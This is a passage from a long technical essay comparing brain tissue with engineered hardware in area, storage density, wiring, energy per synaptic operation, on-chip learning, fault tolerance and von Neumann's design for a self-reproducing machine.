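In August 2026 Podobas, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, estimated how much chip area various artificial neurons and synapses would need. The estimates come from design software that turns the equations for a neuron or synapse into a circuit. They assume a generic 7-nanometre manufacturing process, and nobody has made the chips. Each neuron and synapse has its own circuit, which matches a reference simulation to within about 5 per cent. The ranges come from different ways of rounding numbers inside the circuit.

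| Circuit | What it models | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Running-total neuron | Adds up inputs and fires at a threshold | 439–476 |
| Izhikevich neuron | Also reproduces several firing patterns | 667–826 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron | Ion channels in the membrane | 13,212–52,272 |
| Pair-rule synapse | Strengthens or weakens according to which neuron fires first | 60–92 |
| Triplet-rule synapse | Also takes earlier spikes into account | 106–374 |
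| Reward-rule synapse | Changes only when a reward signal arrives | 538–657 |
| Bayesian synapse | Tracks how often the two neurons fire together | 1,270–1,387 |

Podobas compares the smallest silicon neuron with three biological ones: granule cells (8 µm²), pyramidal cells (25 µm²) and Betz cells (100 µm²). By those figures, the silicon neuron is 4.4 to 55 times the size of a biological one. But the biological figures look too small. A cell body of 25 µm² would be less than 6 µm across, and pyramidal cells are usually two to four times that wide. The numbers 8, 25 and 100 are close to the widths of these cells in micrometres, so widths may have been mistaken for areas. If so, the areas should be roughly 50, 500 and 8,000 µm², and the silicon neuron would be nine times the size of a granule cell, about the same size as a pyramidal cell and much smaller than a Betz cell.

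The biological figures cover only the cell body, although most of a neuron's volume is in its dendrites and axon. The silicon figures cover the logic but not the long wires between neurons.

The gap is much wider for synapses. Podobas estimates that a human synapse occupies about 0.1 µm², so the smallest silicon synapse is 600 times as large and the largest nearly 14,000 times. A tenth of a square millimetre of chip could hold 1,655 synapses with the simplest learning rule but only 78 with the most elaborate. Podobas concludes that making small synapses that can learn is harder than fitting many neurons on a chip.

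As Podobas acknowledges, comparing areas isn't entirely fair because real synapses are three-dimensional. Volume is a better measure. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 1,345 synapses in 2,585 µm³ of one layer of the human entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory. That is about one synapse for every two cubic micrometres. If silicon circuits were only one micrometre thick, the simplest silicon synapse would take up 60 µm³. This is about thirty times the volume of tissue per real synapse, compared with 600 times by area. The most elaborate silicon synapse would still take up about 700 times the volume of tissue per real synapse.

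Time-multiplexing, in which one circuit updates many neurons in turn, changes the comparison even more. The smallest neuron circuit advances a neuron by one time step per cycle, at 129 million cycles a second. If a time step represents a millisecond, the circuit could simulate 129,000 neurons in real time, and its area per neuron would be about 0.003 µm². Synapses can share circuits in the same way. Most of the space then goes to memory, and the area of the logic hardly matters.

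### Storage is already denser than tissue

At 4.7 bits per synapse, the highest of the estimates based on spine size, 10^14 synapses store about 59 terabytes and 10^15 store about 590. The densest mass-produced memory chips are flash, the kind used in phones and solid-state drives.

A flash cell is a transistor with a thin layer that traps electrons. The trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and a cell with 16 distinguishable levels of charge stores four bits, nearly as many as a synapse. Manufacturers deposit hundreds of layers, drill narrow holes through them all and form a cell wherever a hole crosses a layer.

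Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) describes a chip with 332 layers and 37.6 billion bits per square millimetre. According to imec's *NAND flash, industry’s primary storage technology*, an article from a Belgian chip research centre, the layers in such chips are about 40 nanometres apart. The density per unit of volume is therefore

37.6 billion bits per mm² = 37,600 bits per µm²

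332 layers × 0.04 µm = about 13.3 µm

37,600 ÷ 13.3 = about 2,800 bits per µm³

The layers may be further apart than that. TechInsights' *Unlocking the Challenges of 3D NAND Height* gives a height of about 12 µm for stacks of 232 and 236 layers. At that spacing, 332 layers would be about 17 µm high and hold 2,200 bits per µm³.

Human cortex has one synapse per 2 µm³ and stores about 2.4 bits per µm³. Flash stores roughly a thousand times as much in the same volume. The ratio varies by brain region. *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* found high synapse densities in the cortex and hippocampus and low ones in the brainstem and cerebellum. The usual estimates of the whole brain's synapse count, averaged over its 1.3 litres, give between 0.08 and 0.8 synapses per µm³, so flash is far denser whichever figure is right. Even if the finished chip were 100 µm thick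 and the extra thickness stored nothing, it would hold about 380 bits per µm³, some 150 times the density of cortex.

The memory layers needed for 59 to 590 terabytes would fill between 0.17 and 1.7 cubic centimetres, so engineers don't need a breakthrough in storage density to match the brain. Flash may not provide one. imec expects stacks of about 1,000 layers by 2030, with 100 billion bits per square millimetre, but those stacks would be about 30 µm high, so the density per unit of volume would rise by only a fifth. Squeezing the layers closer together makes neighbouring cells interfere with each other and lets trapped charge drift between them.

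### Why a drawer of flash chips is not a brain

Flash stores data densely but can't use it the way a brain does. One of Kioxia's two-terabit chips could hold the strengths of about 425 billion synapses. At the brain's average firing rate, those synapses would carry 300 billion signals a second, and the chip would have to supply 1.4 trillion bits a second to process them. Kioxia (2026) gives the speed of the chip's interface as 4.8 billion bits a second, and even eight data lines at that speed would deliver less than 3 per cent of the required rate. Flash also reads data in large blocks, while processing a spike requires particular synaptic strengths that may be scattered across the memory.

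Writing is slower still. Kioxia reports a write speed of just over 85 megabytes a second, so rewriting the whole chip takes about 50 minutes. The cells also wear out. imec's test devices lasted up to 1,000 rounds of writing and erasing, a number that a cell changing once a day would reach in under three years.

In a brain, a synapse's location determines which two neurons it connects. A machine that can run any wiring diagram has to store this information as data, in addition to each connection's strength. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, nearly eight times as many as the strength takes. Storing both raises the total to between 500 and 5,000 terabytes. Flash is dense enough to hold the extra data, and regular patterns in the wiring would reduce it, but the machine has to fetch more bits each time a neuron fires.

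AI processors can supply data quickly because they keep it in faster but less dense memory. Among 170 accelerators that Olin-Ammentorp examined, the largest memory held 288 gigabytes. Matching the brain's storage would take between 200 and 2,000 accelerators with that much memory. Engineers lack a memory technology that is as dense as flash, as fast as the memory beside a processor, and able to do arithmetic on data without moving it.

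### Thousands of connections on a flat chip

A neuron can send its signal to thousands of others because its axon branches. In a digital chip, an output usually drives only a few inputs, and designers' standard measure of speed is the delay of a gate driving four copies of itself. A gate can drive more, but each extra input and each extra length of wire adds capacitance. Capacitance is the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt, so a gate that drives more capacitance switches more slowly and uses more energy.

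A wire on a chip has a capacitance of roughly 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre. Charging one millimetre of it to 0.7 volts and discharging it again takes

*C* × *V*² = 200 × 10^-15 × 0.49 = about 0.1 × 10^-12 joules

or 0.1 picojoules. The brain spends between 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules on a complete synaptic operation, as worked out below. Sending one pulse along a millimetre of wire can therefore use up the whole allowance before any calculation takes place.

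Long wires are also slow. Resistance and capacitance both increase with length, so the delay grows with the square of the length unless designers add gates along the way to boost the signal. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) pointed out that more and more gates were boosting signals instead of doing useful computing, and that designers were leaving larger regions of the chip without transistors to make room for wires. In modern chips made with CMOS, the standard technology, wires can account for most of the energy lost in switching, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023).

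A flat layout needs longer wires than a three-dimensional one. A million units spaced 10 µm apart would form a square 10 mm wide, but stacked in a cube they would be 1 mm wide. Wires across the cube would be about a tenth as long and use about a tenth of the energy. A chip's transistors are mostly in a single plane, with several layers of wiring above them.

Engineers can use fewer wires by having connections share them. Podobas's software generated a circuit for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Giving every connection its own path would have made the circuit too big for the available hardware, so groups of connections shared an input, at the risk of losing a signal if two arrived together. With a fifth as many inputs as connections, the number of spikes was within 1.5 per cent of that in the version without sharing. Collisions were rare because each neuron was active in only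 0.25 per cent of the time steps. Neurons in brains are also inactive most of the time, which should make sharing practical on a larger scale.

A network can lose connections when software tries to fit it onto the BrainScaleS wafer. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (October 2026), by Bernhard Vogginger and Christian Mayr of TU Dresden, examines how many are lost. Up to 64 neurons share each line, which carries a six-bit address to identify the one that fired. Switches on the receiving chip connect the line to one of 224 drivers, and each driver feeds two rows of synapses. The designers included only one in eight of the possible switches to keep signals clean and save space.

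Vogginger and Mayr tried random networks in which each neuron connects to a fixed share of the others. With 10,000 neurons and a share of 1 per cent, a network needs about a million of the wafer's 44 million synapses, yet the software left more than 10 per cent of the network's synapses unplaced. With a share of 5 per cent, or about 500 inputs per neuron, it left more than a quarter unplaced.

Many synapses were missing because a line arrived at a chip but none of its switches led to a free driver, so every connection from that line to that chip was lost. The losses were not due to a shortage of synapse circuits. A calculation that ignored the missing switches predicted almost no loss for the 1 per cent network until it reached about 13,000 neurons. Vogginger and Mayr used an early version of the mapping software and expect a newer one to do better. But some loss is unavoidable in larger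 networks because there are more lines than drivers.

More flexible wiring would lose fewer connections but take up more space. Each BrainScaleS synapse checks four of the six address bits, and the driver checks the other two. If the synapse checked all six, the wafer could fit larger networks without losing connections. But each synapse would need two more memory cells and two more comparison circuits, so fewer synapses would fit on a chip. The successor, BrainScaleS-2, checks all six bits in the synapse. Its smaller transistors reduce the extra space this takes, but nobody has built it as a whole wafer.

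All of these networks are sparsely connected compared with the brain. Even in the denser one, each neuron had only about a twelfth of the 6,000 inputs that a human neuron has. Putting more synapse circuits on a chip will therefore not help much unless designers also make room for the paths that lead to them.

### Energy per synaptic operation

The brain's efficiency follows from its number of synapses, firing rate and power. Olin-Ammentorp's calculation for the low synapse count is

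10^14 synapses × 0.7 signals per second ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 × 10^12 operations per joule

or 3.5 TOPS/W. With 10^15 synapses it is 35 TOPS/W. An operation therefore takes between 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules, and the tenfold range comes entirely from the uncertainty about how many synapses there are. These figures divide all of the brain's power among its synapses, including what it spends on sending spikes down axons and keeping cells alive. A fair comparison has to include a machine's memory, communication and cooling as well.

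Most of Olin-Ammentorp's 170 accelerators perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach or exceed that. Chip makers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, but a synaptic operation includes both, so their figures should be halved for comparison with the brain. Even after halving, the best chips are within a small factor of the brain's lower figure when only arithmetic is counted.

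Spiking chips use more energy per operation than the brain. *Programmable superconducting neuron with dual-timescale plasticity for ultra-efficient neuromorphic computing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 23.6 picojoules per operation for Intel's 2018 Loihi chip and 5.47 for the more recent Chinese chip Darwin3. Both figures are at least 19 times the brain's, so any saving has to come from performing fewer operations.

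Several experimental devices appear to beat the brain. One approach recovers energy that circuits normally waste. An ordinary circuit loses some energy as heat when it charges a capacitor from a fixed-voltage supply, and loses the rest when it discharges the capacitor to ground. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually, which wastes less energy, and then returns the charge to the supply. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built one that recognises which of four directions an arrow points in a tiny image.

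In measurements, the chip used 0.0078 picojoules per operation, between 4 and 37 times less than the brain. That figure excludes the circuits that decide whether a neuron fires and the losses in the special power supply, which in simulations added about half as much again. The chip can't learn, because its weights are capacitors whose sizes the designers fixed. It also has only 816 synapses in 1.5 square millimetres, or about 1,800 µm² each. A newer process than the chip's 130-nanometre one would shrink the circuits, though capacitors don't shrink as easily as transistors.

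Wang and colleagues used superconductors, which carry current without resistance when they are cold enough. Their neurons consist of Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two superconductors. The junctions produce identical pulses lasting a few picoseconds. Wang and colleagues project from measurements of a small chip that a larger one could reach 93 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), or about 0.011 picojoules per operation.

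The chip runs in liquid helium, at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. If a refrigerator uses 300 watts for every watt of heat it removes, the efficiency falls to 0.31 TOPS/W, less than a tenth of the brain's lower figure. Wang and colleagues call that penalty exaggerated. But thermodynamics requires at least 70 watts to move one watt of heat from that temperature to room temperature, so even with a perfect refrigerator this design would reach only about 1.3 TOPS/W. They project that a version that wastes less power could reach 9 TOPS/W with the full 300-fold penalty, which would be within the brain's range. So far they have built a four-by-four grid of synapses, with neighbours about 300 µm apart.

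Magnetic devices come closest to synapses in size. *Spintronic Neuromorphic Hardware Using Domain Wall-Based Neurons and Quantized Synapses* (Bandekar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated metal strip with a boundary between two regions of opposite magnetisation. A pulse of current moves the boundary, notches in the strip hold it in place, and the boundary's position sets the connection strength. The strip covers 0.225 µm², about twice Podobas's figure for a human synapse.

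Reading all 101,632 synapses in a small simulated network took about 60 picojoules, or 0.0006 picojoules each. Changing one took between 0.9 and 2.36 picojoules, at least three times what the brain uses for a whole operation. That may be acceptable if synapses change far less often than they transmit. But the simulation covers only the strips, not the wires that would connect them or the circuits that would drive them, and in a real chip these could easily use more energy than the strips.

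| Device | Picojoules per operation | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.03–0.3 | The whole organ |
| Most AI accelerators | more than 0.3 | The processor at its rated speed |
| Darwin3 | 5.47 | A working spiking chip |
| Adiabatic chip | 0.0078 | Synapses only, measured |
| Superconducting chip | 0.011 | Projection without cooling |
| The same chip, cooled | 3.2 | Projection with a 300-fold penalty |
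| Low-power superconducting chip, cooled | 0.11 | Projection with a 300-fold penalty |
| Magnetic strip | 0.0006 | Reading only, simulated |

The lowest figures in the table are also the ones that leave out the most.

### How far the physical limits are

The Landauer limit is the minimum heat that erasing one bit can release. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A synaptic operation in the brain uses between 10^7 and 10^8 times as much energy.

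That ratio is a poor guide to how much better than a synapse a device could be. An operation may erase many bits. If a digital circuit erases a hundred of them, the minimum energy is a hundred times higher and the ratio falls to between 10^5 and 10^6. The limit also excludes the energy that wires lose in carrying a signal and the extra energy that keeps heat from flipping a switch at random. In principle, though, a calculation that erases nothing has no such minimum.

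Cooling doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at 4.2 kelvin releases about one-seventieth as much heat as erasing it at room temperature, but the refrigerator uses exactly as much energy as this saves.

Ordinary silicon will reach practical limits long before it reaches the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. At that maximum, each operation would use some 70,000 times the Landauer limit, but silicon would perform more than 130 times as many operations per joule as the higher figure for the brain. If the estimate is roughly right, silicon does not need a new kind of physics to do arithmetic as efficiently as the brain.

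Running circuits more slowly can save energy. Switching power rises with the clock rate and with the square of the voltage, and slower circuits can work at lower voltages. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* suggests that circuits at very low voltages might use 100 times less energy. But transistors leak current even when idle, so below a certain speed, slowing them further wastes more energy than it saves.

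Silicon circuits seem to be faster than they need to be, but engineers can't use the same extra speed to save both area and energy. Time-multiplexing saves area by having one fast circuit serve many neurons. Low-voltage operation saves energy but slows each circuit, so it can serve fewer neurons and the chip needs more circuits. A design can therefore match the brain's size by running fast, or its energy use by running slowly, and still fail to match both. Brains run slowly and have a separate part for every connection, which is feasible only because the parts are so small and fill all three dimensions.

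### A test with one cubic centimetre

A fair test would measure everything in the same object. An average cubic centimetre of human brain has about 66 million neurons and 385 billion synapses, and uses 15 milliwatts. An engineered block of the same size would match it if it met these conditions together:

- The block contains all the memory, wiring and processing for that many neurons and synapses. Fast circuits may serve many neurons in turn if they keep up with real time.
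- Each neuron has about 6,000 inputs, in a pattern taken from real brain tissue after the design is final. The block loses no more than 1 per cent of the connections.
- It delivers 270 billion signals a second on 15 milliwatts, including the power supply and any refrigeration.
- Each synapse stores between four and five bits and can change while the block is running, without wearing out for decades.

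One of Kioxia's flash chips can store all the connection strengths on about half a square centimetre of silicon. But until Kioxia's latest design, each idle chip in a stack drew tens of milliamps. At the voltages such chips use, that takes up about the whole 15-milliwatt power limit before any signal arrives. A brain is the size of 1,300 such blocks, so the builders would also have to connect their block to others within that limit.

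## Learning and self-repair in working hardware

Hardware that matches brain tissue in density and power could still fall short of device parity, because neurons also change with use and the tissue keeps working when some of them die. Engineers have built chips that learn and tolerate faults on a small scale. Machines may not need such chips, since software can change a model's weights on fixed hardware.

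### From seconds to decades

People learn at several speeds. Olin-Ammentorp lists short-term memories that form in seconds, sleep that integrates new knowledge over hours, skills that take days to months to learn, and slower changes over years. During deep sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which integrates them without overwriting what it already stores.

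Most deployed AI models update their weights only before release. During a conversation, a model can use the text it is currently working from, called its context, but its weights stay frozen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives two reasons: malicious users could teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning feedback would probably make it forget its original training eventually. Safety testing is a third reason, because a model that keeps learning drifts away from the version its developers evaluated, as Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is this loss of certification, not the processor time.

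Frozen weights also preserve the savings from batching. Data centres would lose most of these savings if each user's experience changed all the weights, because each user would then need a separate copy.

### Learning from the timing of spikes

In a brain, a synapse can change using only signals that reach it. The best-known rule of this kind is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). If a signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, it may have helped to cause the spike, and the synapse gets stronger. If it arrives just after, the synapse gets weaker. A simple version for a synapse with a strength between 0 and 1 is

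Signal before spike: change = +0.010 × e^(−*t*/20)

Signal after spike: change = −0.012 × e^(−*t*/20)

where *t* is the gap in milliseconds. The constants here are only illustrative. A synapse at 0.500 rises to 0.506 if the signal arrives 10 milliseconds before the spike and falls to 0.493 if it arrives 10 milliseconds after. With a gap of 40 milliseconds before the spike, the gain is only about 0.001.

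The rule is easy to build because it needs no information from elsewhere in the network, but without that information it can't distinguish a useful response from a harmful one. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (Feng and Du, 2026) describes a likely remedy, in which chemicals such as dopamine broadcast a general signal of reward or punishment. Engineers call the result a three-factor rule because a synapse changes according to the incoming signal, the receiving neuron's activity and the reward signal.

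### Sending errors backwards through a grid

A broadcast reward still gives little information about which of many synapses contributed to the result. Backpropagation calculates each weight's contribution to the error. The network processes an example and stores each neuron's output. The algorithm then compares the final output with the right answer and works back through the layers. To find the error of a neuron in an earlier layer, it multiplies the error of each neuron it feeds by the connecting weight, adds the results, and scales the sum by how sensitive the neuron's output was to its input. Each weight changes in proportion to its input multiplied by the error of the neuron it feeds.

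A memristor grid can do the backward sums if current flows the other way. In the two-by-two grid described earlier, the conductances are 10 and 20 microsiemens in the first row and 30 and 5 in the second. With errors of 0.1 and 0.2 volts on the columns, the currents at the rows are

Row 1: 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 microamps

Row 2: 0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 microamps

But the rows and columns then both need circuits for sending and measuring signals, and the chip needs memory for all the stored outputs. Changing the weights is harder still. The usual method is to send a pulse, measure the result and repeat until the conductance is right. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) report in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* that this method uses 387 picojoules per update, more than a thousand times the energy the brain uses for a synaptic operation.

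Engineers therefore usually train a network on ordinary processors and copy the finished weights into the devices. Bandekar and colleagues simulated this for their magnetic strips. Rounding the weights to the few values a strip can hold cut accuracy on pictures of clothing from about 86 to 62 per cent, but more training in software recovered nearly all of the loss.

Learning may not require exact backpropagation. Etter describes feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights. The forward weights gradually adjust until those errors become useful, so the network can learn without a backward copy of its connections.

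### Chips that learn while they run

Renaudineau and colleagues trained arrays of up to 8,064 memristors, without a backward step, to tell four species of bear apart in photographs. Each synapse was a pair of memristors, and its strength was the difference between their conductances. A weak pulse slightly lowered the conductance of one memristor, which strengthened or weakened the synapse depending on which one received it. The team did not check the result of each pulse or aim for an exact value.

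One of their methods, Forward-Forward, shows the network each picture with a correct label and again with a wrong one. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to correct pairs and weakly to wrong ones. This reached 89.5 per cent accuracy, and a variant that needs only one pass reached 89.6. Backpropagation reached 90.0 per cent on the same kind of memristors and about 93.8 in ordinary software. On this task, giving up backpropagation lowered accuracy by half a point or less, while using memristors lowered it by about four points.

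The memristors did only part of the computation. An already trained network reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, and in these experiments software did the multiplications, using the conductances the team had measured. The write pulses for one full training run used 0.25 millijoules, at 35 picojoules each. The team estimates that its newer devices would need 0.84 picojoules per pulse, which is still at least three times the energy the brain uses for a whole synaptic operation.

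The largest of these demonstrations used Loihi 2, Intel's second neuromorphic chip. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained the chip to recognize 40 kinds of object from video, showing it each frame once. When the chip misidentified an input or had stored nothing like it, an unused neuron copied the input into its weights. The chip had 300 such neurons with 1,280 inputs each, or 384,000 synapses, about as many as 64 human neurons have.

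After 25 rounds of video, Loihi 2 was right 90.0 per cent of the time, and it used 0.05 millijoules to make a prediction and learn from the answer. A standard method that rehearses stored examples reached 90.8 per cent on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots, but used 341 times as much energy per example. In a fairer comparison, with nearly the same algorithm on both machines, the Jetson's main processor used 70 times as much energy as Loihi 2 and its graphics processor used 183 times as much, but the Jetson was more accurate, at 93.0 per cent.

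These figures exclude the network that turns each frame into 1,280 numbers. Even an efficient version of that network used 6.7 millijoules per frame on the Jetson, not counting the power the board draws when idle. On the same basis, moving the learning step from the rehearsal method to Loihi 2 would save only about a third of the total energy. The chip also set each neuron's weights only once. It learned by setting the weights of unused neurons, and a machine that works for years would eventually run out of them.

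Smaller results suggest the same. *All On-Board* (2026) ran the learner and its task, balancing a simulated pole on a cart, on Loihi 2. Training succeeded less often than on a laptop processor, but the chip produced the same number of successful learners in about half the time. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) reports that a simulation based on a model of the device reached a final accuracy of 95.3 per cent on handwritten digits, using 2.8 millijoules for training. Olin-Ammentorp objects that this set of digits is 30 years old and too easy to show that a technique will scale.

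### Adding to a trained model without erasing it

A network can lose older skills when new training changes the weights those skills depend on, and better devices would not by themselves prevent this. Researchers described the problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model with 4 billion weights retained earlier facts as it learned new ones. They taught it twenty invented facts, one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. At the end, the model could answer only 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts if the training had repeated each fact in two fixed formats, but 46 per cent if the training had used 24 varied examples per fact.

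Retention of the original fact depended on how the team taught the later ones. In a separate experiment with ten later facts, accuracy on the original fact was 44 to 48 per cent when the team taught the later facts with varied examples, and 8 or 9 per cent when it taught them by repetition, however it had taught the original. Learning a fact initially raised the probability that a model gave to a sentence stating it. Models trained by repetition typically kept 69 per cent of that rise even when they failed every question about the fact. Some of the loss is therefore a failure to use information that is still in the weights, which better training might fix.

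In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues described a language model that can change its own 27 billion weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks the work could be a major turning point. In the test he describes, the model's task was to repair a damaged version of itself. Restoring a lost ability is impressive, but it is a different task from adding new skills for years without losing old ones.

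Developers can also leave a model's weights unchanged and let it keep notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested this with 120 sequences of professional assignments, each with five levels that build on earlier work. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the sequences. An agent must pass each level before trying the next, so these scores reflect general ability as well as learning.

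Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separated the two by running each system with and without its earlier experience. Their measure is

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent, because it gained 15 of the 60 points still available. The best system, which kept its whole history in its context, had an average gain of 25.4 per cent. A more elaborate system that maintained a playbook of lessons gained only 8.6 per cent. *AhaBench* (2026) found that experience helped some models, but that every model lost much of the gain it had shown with hints once the hints stopped.

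Researchers disagree about what will fix this, but the remedies they propose are mostly software. *When Memories Get Good*, a forum essay, predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* treats learning from experience as an ability current systems lack, but suggests that techniques for it may arrive sooner than people expect.

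### Twenty-five years of life and one training run

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life takes about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights from scratch. He counts the whole body, at about 100 watts, because the body helps to gather what the brain learns from:

100 watts × 25 years = about 22 megawatt-hours

Counting only the brain's 20 watts would reduce this to 4.4 megawatt-hours.

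The energy needed to train the model depends on the amount of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. If a 700-watt processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 22 megawatt-hours would train the model on about 750 billion tokens, or about 375 billion words. Ganguli's figure for language models was ten trillion words, which would take about 27 times as much energy. So the equivalence holds for a modest amount of training.

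A model starts from random weights, while a baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. A person ends up with at least 10^14 synapses, ten thousand times the model's number of weights. But the 22 megawatt-hours used to train the model are spread over everyone who uses a copy. With a million users, that is 22 watt-hours each, which would run a human body for 13 minutes.

A single update to a model also takes little energy. By the same rule of thumb, one pass through 24 examples of 50 tokens each in a model with 4 billion weights takes about 50 joules, which a person uses in half a second. A real update would take more, because it needs several passes and uses the processor inefficiently. Even so, the arithmetic is a smaller obstacle than the forgetting and the need to test the model again.

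### Wear, faults and injury

A device that keeps learning throughout its life must withstand repeated rewriting. Renaudineau and colleagues applied 1.5 million weak pulses to each of four memristors, and all four still responded gradually afterward. One training run used about 1,000 pulses per memristor, so an array could learn more than a thousand tasks in succession.

Continuous learning is harder for the chip to sustain. The weak pulses can only lower a memristor's conductance, and after 2,000 to 3,000 of them its response becomes irregular. A strong pulse then has to restore the memristor, which erases what it stored. A synapse that changed once a minute and spread the pulses evenly over its two memristors would need restoring after about four days. The chip would have to save the synapse's strength elsewhere and write it back afterward. The memristors had not failed when the test ended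 at 1.5 million pulses each, but at one change a minute, that many pulses would last less than six years.

Memristors also vary in how they respond to pulses. In most of the 1,268 that the team examined, conductance fell almost linearly with the number of pulses, but in some it barely changed or rose instead. Stored values were steadier. After 90 days, 90.7 per cent of 3,456 devices had drifted by less than 3 microsiemens, on a range from 16 to 100 microsiemens.

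A network can learn to compensate for faulty devices if it has some redundancy. A single-layer network scored 93.3 per cent in software but only 69.5 per cent on memristors, while a two-layer network fell only from 93.8 to 90.0 per cent. The extra layer spreads the information over more devices, so each fault matters less. But weights adapted to one array's faults may not work in another, so a trained network may be harder to copy than one on digital hardware.

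Makers of wafer-scale chips, which use a whole silicon wafer as one processor, deal with faults more directly. At one serious flaw per ten square centimetres, a wafer of 460 square centimetres would have about 46, so a design that needed every circuit would almost never work. Manufacturers instead divide the wafer into hundreds of thousands of small cores, including spares. They test the cores, switch off the bad ones and route connections around them. This works well for manufacturing flaws. If a core fails later, the machine itself must find the fault and recover any data the core held.

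Brains handle gradual and scattered losses well. Feng and Du attribute this partly to redundancy, since other pathways can compensate when one fails. After a small stroke, surviving areas often take over some of the lost work, and practice helps. But adults replace few, if any, lost cortical neurons, and long axons in the brain and spinal cord seldom regrow. The rest of the brain also can't fully compensate for the loss of some parts. Olin-Ammentorp notes that without the hippocampus, learning new information becomes difficult or impossible. In Parkinson's disease, the death of one vulnerable type of cell disrupts movement even though most of the brain survives. A broken chip is easier to deal with, because its owner can replace it and reload the weights from a backup.

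### Changeable software on rigid hardware

A computer can learn without changeable transistors because its memory holds the weights, and a program can rewrite them by STDP, backpropagation or any other rule. Ordinary working memory can also be rewritten practically without limit. On this view, plasticity is a property of the stored numbers, and building it into each device only restricts which rules a machine can use.

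The Loihi 2 results support this objection more than they first appear to. Loihi 2 is a digital chip. Its synapses are 8-bit numbers in memory, and it saves energy because the circuits that update them sit next to that memory and run at low power. The Jetson learned the same objects more accurately without any special synapses, but it used more energy. That matters far more in a small battery-powered robot than in a data centre.

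Plastic devices could still be better than digital memory if a machine had to store and update far more weights than digital memory can hold close to its circuits. Nobody has shown this advantage, because the learning arrays built so far are tiny. Olin-Ammentorp favours more research on learning in hardware but thinks that learning after release may be useful only in certain settings, such as where sensors may become damaged or blocked.

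The trial proposed earlier, of a robot working alone on 20 watts, could settle this if it compared three versions of the robot, all starting with the same trained model. The first would keep its weights frozen and write notes. The second would update its weights on ordinary digital chips. The third would use plastic devices and follow the digital version's learning rule as closely as possible. All three would do the same sequence of unfamiliar jobs for six months, and the researchers would disable 5 per cent of each robot's memory halfway through. They would measure gain as Asawa and colleagues do and retest the robots on their earliest jobs.

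If the robot with frozen weights did as well as the others, machines would not need to change their weights while working, let alone their devices. If both learning robots beat it equally, weight changes would matter, but ordinary memory would be enough to store them. Plastic devices would be necessary at that power level only if the robot that used them clearly learned more or forgot less than the digital one, and better digital chips could not match it.

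## How a machine can reproduce, and what has been built

A device that matched a neuron in every other way would be of little use if nobody could make 86 billion of them. Wilczek wants engineers to learn to build machines that reproduce, and in his 2021 column he points to a design that John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s. The design is logically sound, and cells work in much the same way. The physical machines built so far fall far short of it, because all of them have relied on people for finished parts, assembly or steering, and often for more than one of these.

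### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann pictured a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. According to NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), the machine follows instructions on a tape. It checks each part it picks up, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together.

To copy itself, a machine seems to need a complete description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever. Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate* compares this to an architect drawing a perfect blueprint of the studio where the blueprint is kept. The blueprint would have to include a small copy of itself, which would have to include a smaller one.

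Von Neumann escaped the regress by giving the machine four parts:

- A, the constructor, builds whatever a description specifies.
- B, the copier, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- C, the controller, runs A and B in the right order.
- D, the description, specifies A, B and C, but not D.

Reproduction then takes three steps:

1. C starts A, which reads D and builds a new A, B and C.
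2. C starts B, which copies D symbol by symbol.
3. C attaches the copy of D to the new machine and releases it.

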